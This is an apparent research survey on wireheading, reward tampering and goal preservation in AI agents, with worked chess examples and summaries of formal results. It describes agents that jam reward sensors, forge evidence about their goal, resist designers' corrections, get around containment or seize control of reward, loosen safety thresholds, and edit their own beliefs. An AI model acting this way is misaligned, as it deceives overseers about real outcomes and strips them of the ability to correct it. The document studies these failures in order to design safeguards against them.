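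The three theorems support the view that intelligence alone does not lead to wireheading, at least through goal rewriting. A very capable agent will keep its goal if it foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its current utility function.

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because it scores the future by its future goal, not because of the Legg–Hutter definition. Scoring the future this way is a separate design choice from using reward as the goal, so a hedonistic agent that started out valuing real wins would make the same swap as one that started out valuing reward. If anything, the definition counts against the swap, because an agent that adopts "always 1" and stops trying to win will receive less reward from its environment, which lowers its score on the measure, Υ.

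A realistic agent can still tamper with its percepts, which Theorem 16 does not cover. Suppose a realistic agent's utility is its reward, and it can jam its reward sensor at 1. It values honest play at 6, rewriting its goal to "always 1" at about 1, and jamming the sensor at 10. It therefore keeps its goal and jams the sensor, because that goal has been reward all along. A realistic agent that values real wins has no such reason to jam the sensor.

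Omohundro makes the same distinction with a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its utility function is to maximise the number in the register, it can increase the number without playing, but it has no reason to do so if its utility function concerns the games it actually wins. Omohundro's broader claim that almost all systems will protect their measurements of utility from corruption therefore holds only if the measurement is not itself the goal.

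### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

Omohundro and Bostrom expect almost any rational agent to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues that instrumental rationality, which means taking the means to one's ends, does not require this. Its reason is that abandoning a goal makes an agent less likely to achieve it, but by the time the agent fails to achieve it, it no longer has that goal.

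In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. She does not press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. According to the paper, she is never irrational, because she never neglects a goal she has at the time.

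The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and must keep her goal to get one. A realistic agent would judge the matter the same way, since it values the future by its present goal, including any period when it would no longer have that goal.

One of the paper's authors defends the argument with the case of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday and declines cake on Tuesday. The author does not count this as a failure, because eating cake was no longer her goal by Tuesday. Ronya would also have had no failures if she had kept the goal and eaten the cake, so the two options are equal.

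Keeping the goal and swapping it would not be equally good for an agent that sometimes fails. The chess agent loses 40% of its games. If losses count as failures only while it has the goal of winning, it can avoid all future failures by dropping that goal. Much like the hedonistic agent, an agent designed to minimise failures counted this way would therefore have a reason to abandon any goal it could not be sure of achieving.

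The paper claims only that swapping goals would not be instrumentally irrational, not that agents will do it, and it accepts that agents may preserve their goals for other reasons. Another participant in the discussion thinks people will probably build agents that judge the future by their present values, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't.

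The critic is right about agents that use their present goal to plan for the future, as agents in most formal models do. But the objection shows that the argument depends on agents planning this way. If intelligence is defined only as skill in choosing means to a goal, an intelligent agent could judge its future by either its present goal or its future one. The definition alone therefore doesn't determine whether the agent would keep its goal or swap it for an easier one.

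### Agents that make mistakes

Yampolskiy describes a consensus among researchers that agents that can predict the consequences of modifying themselves will choose not to wirehead. He disagrees and considers the problem unsolved for rational self-improving agents above a certain level of ability.

Yampolskiy's main objection is that no real agent can perfectly predict the consequences of modifying itself. He discusses an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die. Yampolskiy points out that Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, whereas a real agent would have to analyse it and might get the answer wrong. An agent that judged its self-modifications with 99% accuracy would still get one decision in a hundred wrong. Yampolskiy expects a superintelligent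 machine to make trillions of decisions per second, so he concludes that it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

This overstates the danger, because most of those decisions would not be about changing the agent's goal, and not every error would damage the goal. An agent that wrongly rejects a good rewrite misses an improvement but keeps its goal. It can also reject every rewrite it doesn't fully understand, as the Gödel machine has to. But even small risks add up over many rewrites. If each accepted rewrite has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of surviving 100 rewrites. After 500 rewrites, the chance is below 1%.

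Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might realise that its overall "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general, and then switch to easier ones. This describes a hedonistic agent well. A realistic chess agent has no such meta-goal, because its utility function scores only wins. Learning that another goal would be easier to fulfil would not change how it scores its options.

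In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) worked out which kinds of error grow over time. They started from the realistic agent and considered four flaws: a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, too little concern for the future, and failure to choose the best action.

The first three errors do not grow, and the ability to self-modify does not make them worse, because the agent still picks the best successor according to its nearly correct knowledge. For example, if its utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, its expected loss of future value never exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.2 out of a possible 10.

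The fourth error can grow exponentially. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent that may choose any option whose expected total utility is within ε of the best. They prove that by step t, the policy it has adopted can be worse than the original by as much as

ε/γ^(t − 1)

up to the maximum possible loss of 1/(1 − γ). At the start, the agent counts a loss at step t as only γ^(t − 1) times its full size. A disaster in the distant future can therefore seem too small to matter when the agent chooses its successor.

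For example, suppose the chess agent tolerates a loss of ε = 0.1. It could adopt a successor that plays honestly for 39 games and then deliberately loses every game. From game 40 onwards, this gives up all the remaining value of 6. Discounted to the time of the choice, however, that loss is only 6 × 0.9^39, or about 0.099, which is within the agent's tolerance. Tětek and colleagues compare this agent with one that cannot modify itself and keeps its losses within ε in every situation. That agent would choose again at game 40, when giving up 6 would far exceed its tolerance.

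This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would decline so badly. They also assume that nobody can step in to correct the agent. With ε = 0, their result reduces to Theorem 16. With any ε above zero, the guarantee weakens over time until it disappears, so being nearly rational does not ensure that an agent keeps its goal permanently.

Their result partly supports Yampolskiy, but it does not settle the case of the unknown pill. In their model, the agent always knows exactly which policy it is adopting, even if it is wrong about the outside world. They also leave open whether an agent that knew it was prone to error would be more reluctant to modify itself. Knowing this might not help much, because the agent could also make mistakes when reasoning about its own errors.

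An agent might also keep its goal but lose the ability to pursue it. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that a self-modifying agent can still learn reliably from a limited number of examples, whatever the data are like, if and only if the models it can switch to have a fixed limit on their complexity. Without such a limit, changes that are rational by the agent's own utility function can make a learnable task unlearnable. Their proposed safeguard accepts a change only if it improves performance on validation data and keeps complexity below a cap.

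It is unclear how well any of this applies to current systems. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the proofs of goal preservation as conditional results about idealised agents. When a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, people must recheck whether earlier guarantees still hold. The survey treats it as an open question whether improvement mechanisms built on large language models preserve authorised goals over many rounds of revision.

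### What people do

The usual human comparison is Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user pleasant delusions. Yampolskiy calls it one of the best attempts to refute ethical hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself.

Someone who refuses to enter the machine may accept that they would be perfectly content inside, but they judge that future by what they value now, such as real friends and real achievements, as the realistic agent does. But a person who values only pleasant experiences can enter without changing their values, just as a reward maximiser can jam its sensor without changing its goal. Entering the machine is therefore more like faking percepts than rewriting a goal, for which Gandhi's pill is the closer parallel.

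A refusal is only weak evidence about what people value, though, because they might distrust the machine or prefer the life they already have. To separate these motives, we could ask people to imagine that their present life is the simulation and that they can leave it. Someone who would refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it seems to care more about keeping their familiar life than about whether it is real.

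Another objection to the comparison is that many people do seek direct stimulation, for instance by taking drugs. Yampolskiy replies that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals more or less arbitrarily, so those without a strong goal have little reason not to wirehead. He thinks people devoted to a cause are much less likely to do so. To support this, he cites a finding that more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs, which he attributes to a greater tendency to explore. That finding is about trying drugs, so it is weak evidence about whether intelligent people would give up their goals for drugs.

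People sometimes accept changes to their goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake later, though they do not particularly value it yet. This might still serve an existing goal, such as becoming a person who cares for someone else. But Bostrom also observes that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what their values are. So human behaviour shows that intelligent beings can refuse an easier source of satisfaction, but not that they reliably protect their goals.

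### An agent that resists correction

An agent with goal-content integrity would protect a mistaken goal as well as a good one. Suppose a designer wants a chess agent to win but accidentally gives it a utility function equal to the share of the opponent's pieces that the agent captures in each game. The agent expects to capture 80% of them, so with γ = 0.9 it values its future at 8. After a correction, it would play to win and capture only 50%, which is worth 5 under its present utility function. The agent would therefore give up anything it values at less than 3 to prevent the correction.

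Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist its designer's changes to its utility function. Their theorems do not model this directly, because in their model only the agent can change its utility function. But a realistic agent would judge a designer's change as it would judge its own. A hedonistic agent that had adopted "always 1" might also resist, to keep its easy goal. An ignorant agent would not resist, because it does not foresee that the correction would change what it does.

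Preventing access to the utility function may not solve the problem. Lenat did this with Eurisko by separating the code that judged its results from the code it could change. Yampolskiy expects this to work for early systems, but thinks a superintelligent one would break through the barrier or persuade someone else to do so. Omohundro similarly argues that an agent that feels revulsion at changing its own code could build a second agent to do the work for it. Another proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the agent's utility so that the agent neither gains nor loses from a particular event, such as a change to its goal. Yampolskiy thinks an agent could get around this too, by acting indirectly or through others.

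The same conflict arises if the designer plans a change of goal from the beginning, as Hibbard did with his agent's training phase. If training has its own goal, a realistic agent will, during training, judge the switch to its real goal by how much it will learn, and may try to prevent it. After the switch, it may try to remove any instruction to return to training. Everitt and colleagues point out that realistic agents may also modify themselves to stop exploring, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

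A designer can avoid the conflict over a planned switch by writing both phases into a single utility function over histories, which scores learning up to a certain step and wins after it. The agent then values winning after the switch from the start, so it has no reason to prevent the switch. This works only if the designer can specify the later goal in advance.

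## Can an agent learn what to value without corrupting the evidence?

For many tasks, the designer cannot specify the goal in advance. Everitt and Hutter give the example of making people happy, which nobody knows how to write as a utility function. Even a designer who could define happiness would have to do so in terms of the agent's model of the world, which may be unreadable if it is a neural network. The alternative is value learning, in which the agent is uncertain which utility function is right and infers it from evidence. But this evidence reaches the agent through its percepts, so an agent that can tamper with its percepts can also tamper with the evidence.

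Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent of this kind. It starts with a probability for each of many utility functions and has a rule for updating those probabilities as its history grows. The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ P(h|a) Σ P(u|h) u(h)

The first sum covers every history h that might follow the action, and the second covers every utility function u. The LessWrong discussion *Value learners and wireheading* explains that the agent scores each possible future by the beliefs about utility it would hold if that future happened.

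Suppose a chess agent is about to play a child and doesn't know whether the parent wants it to win or to let the child win. It considers the two equally likely. It wins 60% of games when it tries and can always lose on purpose. The result the parent wants has utility 1 and the other has utility 0. If the agent doesn't ask, its expected utility is 0.5, whether it plays to win or loses on purpose. If it asks, half the time the parent tells it to win and its expected utility is 0.6, and half the time the parent tells it to lose and its utility is 1. Its expected utility from asking is therefore 0.8, so it has a reason to ask.

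The agent could do better still by forging a note that tells it to lose. If the update rule P(u|h) counts the note as the parent's answer, the agent becomes certain that losing is right, loses, and scores 1. A better rule would ignore notes that the agent wrote itself, which is possible because the history includes its actions. Dewey's formula leaves the choice of rule to the designer. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some kinds of agent would manipulate their own value learning, and described an "indifferent" agent that would not.

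### Reward as evidence about an unknown goal

Everitt and Hutter chose a rule they call value reinforcement learning. A judge scores each state of the world, s, by the true utility function, which the agent doesn't know. As before, the agent sees only r, the number its sensor delivers.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, B, predicts what will happen: B(s|a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r|s) is the probability that the sensor delivers r in that state. The second, C, is about the goal, and C(u) is the agent's initial probability that u is the true utility function. When the agent receives r in state s, it discards every utility function that gives s any other value and scales up the rest in proportion. The result is C(u|s,r), and the value of an action is

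V(a) = Σ B(s|a) B(r|s) C(u|s,r) u(s)

where the sum covers all states, rewards and utility functions.

This looks like an improvement on maximising reward, because the formula scores the state and uses the reward only as evidence. Yet Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, this agent values every action exactly as a reward maximiser does. The proof is short. After the agent receives r in state s, the only utility functions left are those with u(s) = r. They all give the state the same utility, r, so their weighted average is also r:

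Σ C(u|s,r) u(s) = r

Putting r into the formula for V(a) in place of this sum gives

V(a) = Σ B(s|a) B(r|s) r

which is the expected reward.

In their chess example, the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the agent can choose between a neutral position and a loss. It considers two utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The first, which is the true one, assigns −1 to a loss, and the second assigns 1. The agent gives the first a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3.

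Going for the neutral position has a value of 0. If the agent loses and jams its sensor at 1, only the second utility function fits a reward of 1 for a loss. The agent will then be certain that it was supposed to lose, so losing and jamming the sensor has a value of 1. It therefore loses on purpose and manipulates the evidence so that losing appears to have been the goal.

The result of this proof comes from the agent's update rule. The agent's goal is not reward, and the proof does not mention the Legg–Hutter measure. The agent may know through B that it has jammed its sensor, but under C the delivered number still counts as the judge's. An agent that used all its knowledge would learn nothing about its goal from a jammed sensor.

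If the designer could specify how the sensor alters the judge's number in each state, the agent could maximise the number the judge issues. Everitt and Hutter think this would probably solve the problem directly, but they fear that writing the specification is too hard in most cases, because the designer would have to recognise a tampered sensor inside an opaque model. So the equivalence holds for value learners that take their evidence at face value, which are the easiest kind to build. Everitt and Hutter expect the same trouble for agents that learn from a person's actions or advice instead of from reward.

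### A test that tampering fails

Everitt and Hutter's solution uses the disagreement between B and C. If the chess agent loses and jams its sensor at 1, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, but C assigns only a 1/3 probability to a loss being worth 1. They allow an action only if B and C give every reward the same probability in every state the action might lead to.

Losing with the sensor jammed at 1 fails this test. Losing with an accurate sensor passes, and its value is

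2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

The neutral position is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers it, as the designer would want. The agent doesn't need a list of forbidden tricks, because the test only compares two sets of probabilities.

The general theorem follows from the update rule. For an allowed action, B(r|s) equals C(r|s), the total weight of the utility functions that give s the value r. This is also the number that the update divides by, so the two cancel. On average, the agent's beliefs about its goal after the reward equal its beliefs before it, and the value becomes

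V(a) = Σ B(s|a) C(u) u(s)

The reward has dropped out of the agent's objective, so the agent gains nothing by influencing it, but can still learn what to value. Everitt and Hutter compare this learning to checking the fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. They adapted this condition from Armstrong's principle of conservation of expected ethics.

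The theorem assumes that B and C agree in every state where the sensor is accurate, and that at least one action passes the test. It also assumes that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it, so the theorem doesn't cover accidents or tampering by anyone else. The candidate utility functions must also ignore the state of the sensor, as in the theorem about world-state utility.

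The most restrictive assumption is that the agent takes one action and receives one reward. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test, because the agent expects 0 there. (In the lost position it fails by Everitt and Hutter's own definition, since neither utility function assigns 0 to a loss, although they write that it passes there too.) A stuck sensor does no harm in a single step, but over a longer period the agent would have lost its source of evidence. Everitt and Hutter expect the agent to prefer an informative sensor in that case, but they leave the extension to many steps as an open question.

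They also tested the idea with a small program. The agent could move to any of 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor modes: accurate, sign reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. There were seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. A reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The agent with the consistency test always chose an action that passed the test, and under most settings the only actions that passed led to states with an accurate sensor.

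To make B and C agree, the second agent first had to calculate C from B, using just two well-chosen states where the experimenters knew the sensors were accurate. The program therefore confirms that the algebra works and that C can be calculated from very little information. It doesn't test whether a system that has to learn its own model of the world could make B and C agree.

### Evidence that fits two goals

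If an agent considers every possible utility function, one of them will just return the sensor's reading. Everitt and Hutter point out that this function fits any reward the agent could ever receive, with or without tampering. They suggest that the weight the agent initially gives it may be too small to matter.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, are less hopeful. They analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations, and conclude that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". When people send a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this conclusion, and it gives the agent a reason to take control of the reward.

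Suppose a chess-playing agent considers two hypotheses, that reward comes from winning and that it comes from the sensor's reading. Their predictions differ only when someone interferes with the sensor. The agent can therefore test them by jamming the sensor at 1 and forfeiting a game. If it still receives a reward of 1, the first hypothesis has made a false prediction.

The argument from this ambiguity to a dangerous agent has six assumptions:

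- The agent can form hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person can.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias against the sensor hypothesis.
- Testing the two hypotheses against each other costs little.
- If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, such as taking control of the reward, it is probably possible for an agent with enough different actions available.
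- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents, such as people trying to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

The third and fourth assumptions depend on each other, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Let p be the agent's probability for the sensor hypothesis, and suppose the agent has m games left and wins 60% of them by honest play. The test costs it one game. If the sensor hypothesis is true, the agent can then collect 1 per game instead of 0.6. Testing is worthwhile if

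m > 1.5 (1 − p)/p

With p = 0.1, the agent should test if it has at least 14 games left. If the sensor hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than the other hypothesis, AIXI's weights make it about a million times less likely, and the test is worthwhile only if the agent has at least about 1.6 million games left. A bias against the sensor hypothesis therefore delays the test but doesn't prevent it if the agent is patient enough.

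Cohen accepts that the third assumption can fail for an agent that has only seen chess, because "The world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is far shorter than a description of the Earth that includes a computer with a reward stored in its memory. But Cohen expects economically useful agents to model the real world anyway, so the sensor would add little to the description. The fourth assumption fails for a myopic agent, one that cares only about the near future, because even a short test uses up much of the time it cares about.

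The fifth fails if physical barriers put the reward out of reach. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) had already warned that a reward-based agent able to take over the world could secure maximal reward. The paper proposes sealing the agent in a room with a human operator and making it care only about reward received before the door opens. Cohen thinks such a room could work but doubts that many developers would go to the trouble.

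Other critics, including the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, argue that a motive doesn't follow from the first assumption, because an agent might understand exactly how its reward arises without wanting any. In one version of the objection, a monk knows that a narcotic would feel more rewarding than meditation, but refuses it because it would change what he wants, much as a realistic agent refuses to rewrite its goal.

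Cohen answers that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. For example, an agent that plays each of many unfamiliar video games 50 times has to find out what raises the score in each one and then do it. A critic responded that the agent might do this because it likes games, and Cohen replied that its deeper reasons make no difference to what it does. That is fair for the games themselves, but the reasons could matter if the agent could raise the score by breaking the console, because an agent that likes games has a reason not to. This objection is about what training produces, so it has less force against an idealised agent that is designed to treat reward as evidence about its goal.

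A third hypothesis is that the goal is to win and the sensor's reading is evidence of a win only while nobody has tampered with it. This hypothesis correctly predicts that a jammed sensor will deliver 1, so no observation refutes it either. An agent that favoured it would have no reason to jam the sensor. Since observations don't settle which goal is correct, the one the agent pursues depends on its initial beliefs.

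### What richer feedback changes

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked how well any agent could do when its observed reward may differ from the true reward. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

Without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can do reliably well. For every world with true reward R(s), there is a mirror-image world in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption exactly hides the difference. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and so behaves the same way, which means that if it averages a true reward of 0.9 in one, it averages 0.1 in the other. The robot can't tell from the rewards it observes whether the reward in the shower is corrupt or whether the reward for baking cakes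 is. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the true world. They prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

They then made the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states could be corrupt, that the agent could move freely and stay wherever it liked, and that high true rewards were common. They compared a reward maximiser with an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. In the worst case, both lose an average of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the loss is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

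The second agent has no incentive to tamper, because its goal is true reward rather than observed reward, but it can still end up in a corrupt state, such as the shower, by mistake. It explores, decides which observed reward is the best sign of a high true reward, and settles in the state that shows it, without finding out if that state is corrupt.

Part of the problem is that in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If a state inflates its own reward, the agent has no other evidence that the reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen what they think of it standing in the shower.

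Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and the agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. With ordinary feedback, the true rewards could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1, because either observation might be false. If the agent instead gets a report on both states from each state, and both reports give 0 and 1, it can be sure these are the true rewards, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

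An agent that can reach every state will learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if at most q states are corrupt and it can observe each reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With three corrupt states, seven reports are enough, because at least four will be correct, which is a majority. Under the same conditions, the average regret of the agent that seeks true reward falls to zero.

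Everitt and colleagues think two kinds of feedback could realistically meet these conditions: stories, which can describe almost any state from almost anywhere, and careful human evaluation when the agent is back in the laboratory. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward function from what a person does, is less secure because the person's actions mainly give information about nearby states. In one counterexample, the agent always misreads the person's action in one of two states. Either its perception is faulty or the person likes that state, and the agent can't tell which. It considers faults less likely, so it stays there permanently, although the person prefers the other state.

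The positive result covers faults that depend on where the agent is, such as a broken sensor, but not a judge who makes the same mistake about the shower wherever the agent asks. When better feedback is unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, or choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. Under the easy conditions, this keeps average regret to at most about 0.06 if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt. The general version of this agent is too demanding to run in practice.

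### Learning and acting at the same time

An agent that keeps learning its goal while it acts may be able to influence the people who supply the feedback, as well as the sensor. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering in their later work on reward tampering. For example, a program that earns reward when a user enters the correct password can earn more reward by revealing the password while asking for it.

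In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) extended the theory to many steps. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change which reward function it should expect to end up with, on average. In their main example, a child who wants career advice can ask either parent. The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The answer becomes the child's reward function, and a banker's reward of 10 is easier to get than a doctor's reward of 1. If the child knows what each parent will say, it picks its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

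Such an agent will even give up reward to rig the outcome. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never takes an option that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. Every riggable process leads to such a choice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

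Unriggability is still not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function rewards it for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. It still has a 50% chance of each reward function, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded when the other side wins, so it can lose on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

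Everitt and Hutter's consistency test has a similar gap. If their chess agent gave its two utility functions equal weight, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass the test, because the agent would expect each number half the time with or without the swap. The agent gains nothing from the swap in their single-step setting, but in later steps it could act on the opposite of what the judge meant.

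Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function is a fact about the environment that the agent's actions can reveal but not change. The child's process meets this condition if the child knows that the parents agree, because asking either one then only reveals an existing answer.

Any learning process can meet the condition if the agent learns about a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, because what it writes is not evidence of what that person would have written.

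Armstrong and colleagues compared the two approaches in a 12-square grid, where an agent could collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor) and lost 0.1 per move. An ordinary agent treated both careers as equally likely until it reached a parent, then adopted the answer of the first parent it reached. A counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would have given if it had gone straight to her, which the experimenters also treated as correct.

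| Answers the agent expects | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each parent, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

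In the first case, the ordinary agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids a question because it knows it would dislike the answer. In a fourth case, the parents agree, and the agents know this but think "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely to be the parents' answer. The two agents behave alike, and both average 5.2.

The grid was so simple that the experimenters could define exactly what counted as asking the mother. In the real world, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, someone would have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply to its own observations. They also expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle a great deal in advance. An agent can learn its goal without having a reason to corrupt the evidence, but only if the designer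 has first specified correctly what counts as evidence.

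## Is every goal that can be built a proxy open to exploitation?

Every remedy so far requires the designer to get something right, such as a utility function that ignores the sensor or a rule for what counts as evidence. A sceptic can object that changing the goal only moves the problem. If people can't state exactly what they want, any goal they build is a proxy, and a capable agent may raise the proxy without improving what it stands for, or while making that worse. This failure, called proxy capture, could happen even to an agent that receives no reward and never fakes a percept.

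A goal about the state of the world might leave out something that matters, or refer to a concept that the agent's model doesn't contain. The agent might also be able to set the internal variable that represents the goal.

### Goals that leave something out

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a reading on the grid crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, which makes outages rarer but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

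The agent's goal concerns real outages, and doing this reduces their number, so the agent is faking nothing. The mistake is in what the designer asked for, so protecting the agent's percepts would not help. Once the designer notices the trick, they can add a rule that forbids it. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually patch any one failure they have identified, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

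### Concepts that shift or go missing

A goal can also fail because the agent learns more about the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designer defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its utility function now refers to something that its best model doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

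De Blanc proposes translating the old goal into the new model. In his example, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. If the program translates a position into the other model, predicts the effect of a step there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by predicting the step directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see.

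The best translation matched the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent still knew where to go. It matched the new middle position to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half, which makes other goals harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four old positions, the translated goal would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five new positions and about 0.5 to the third. The designer might have meant either, and the structure of the two models isn't enough to determine which. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

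De Blanc points out that AIXI avoids such crises because its goal concerns percepts, and the set of possible percepts stays the same however much its model changes. He still finds this unsatisfactory, because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that people want in the world. A goal defined by percepts also gives the agent a reason to fake them. Defining the goal by states of the world can remove that reason, but the goal may then lose its meaning when the model changes.

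The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly care about things they infer rather than observe, such as whether someone they will never meet is happy. In a mathematical model of a person, these are latent variables, unobserved quantities that the model uses to explain observations. People also want the real thing, not just a favourable estimate of it. But a variable in the person's model may not correspond to anything in the world or in an AI's model. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but a better model will contain no ghosts whose happiness the AI could increase.

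An AI that instead relies on people's estimates can go wrong in another way. Suppose it shows people pictures of possible worlds to rank. People give a low rank to worlds in which they notice mass graves, usually in pictures of news reports, but they miss killings that no picture shows. The AI may infer that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. Wentworth compares this to wireheading, because the AI raises people's estimate of how good the world is without making the world better.

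Neither de Blanc nor Wentworth shows that every concept will fail. Wentworth expects even an alien with a very different model to recognise trees, because they form a repeating pattern that is useful for prediction. A won chess game is an even easier case because the rules define it exactly. Hibbard's proposal, in which the agent matches a description to something in its learned model, could work for concepts like these. But the agent will have nothing to match if the description rests on a mistake about what exists.

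### Setting the goal's variable directly

An agent that computes its utility from its beliefs has to store those beliefs somewhere. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a cleaning robot that gets more reward the tidier it believes the room is. If it can edit its own memory, it might overwrite the stored belief with whichever belief gives the most reward, or replace its belief-updating routine with one that treats every observation as evidence of a tidy room. Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't obviously prevent this, because the robot could edit the result after calculating it correctly.

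In 2011, a critic of Dewey's proposals made a more general version of this argument on an internet forum. Any machine that maximises expected utility must contain hardware that calculates it, so the machine can be seen as two machines, one that does the calculation and one that chooses actions to maximise the result. On this view, every utility maximiser is a reward maximiser with an internal reward signal.

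Dewey replied, as Demski and Garrabrant later did about their reward box, that the agent judges its plans by its current utility function. Suppose the cleaning robot predicts that the room has a 90% chance of being tidy if it cleans and a 30% chance if it edits its memory. An agent that scores the predicted room gives 0.9 to cleaning and 0.3 to editing. An agent that scores the predicted contents of its memory gives 0.9 to cleaning and 1 to editing, so only this agent has a reason to tamper with its memory, although both have the same hardware.

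The critic's argument therefore fails as a claim about all utility maximisers. It does apply to the design Majha and colleagues consider, because their robot's reward at each step depends on the belief it will hold at that step, and the robot plans to maximise this reward. Dewey conceded in the forum that his account of wireheading was unconvincing and needed strengthening.

His reply can also fail if the agent is not a single planner. Demski and Garrabrant sketch an agent with one subsystem that tries to form accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well the agent is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easier to fool the first than to improve the world. They admit that treating subsystems as agents with their own goals is not very realistic, but they expect a similar conflict to arise by accident when developers search a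 large space of programs for one that performs well, because the resulting program may pursue a different objective.

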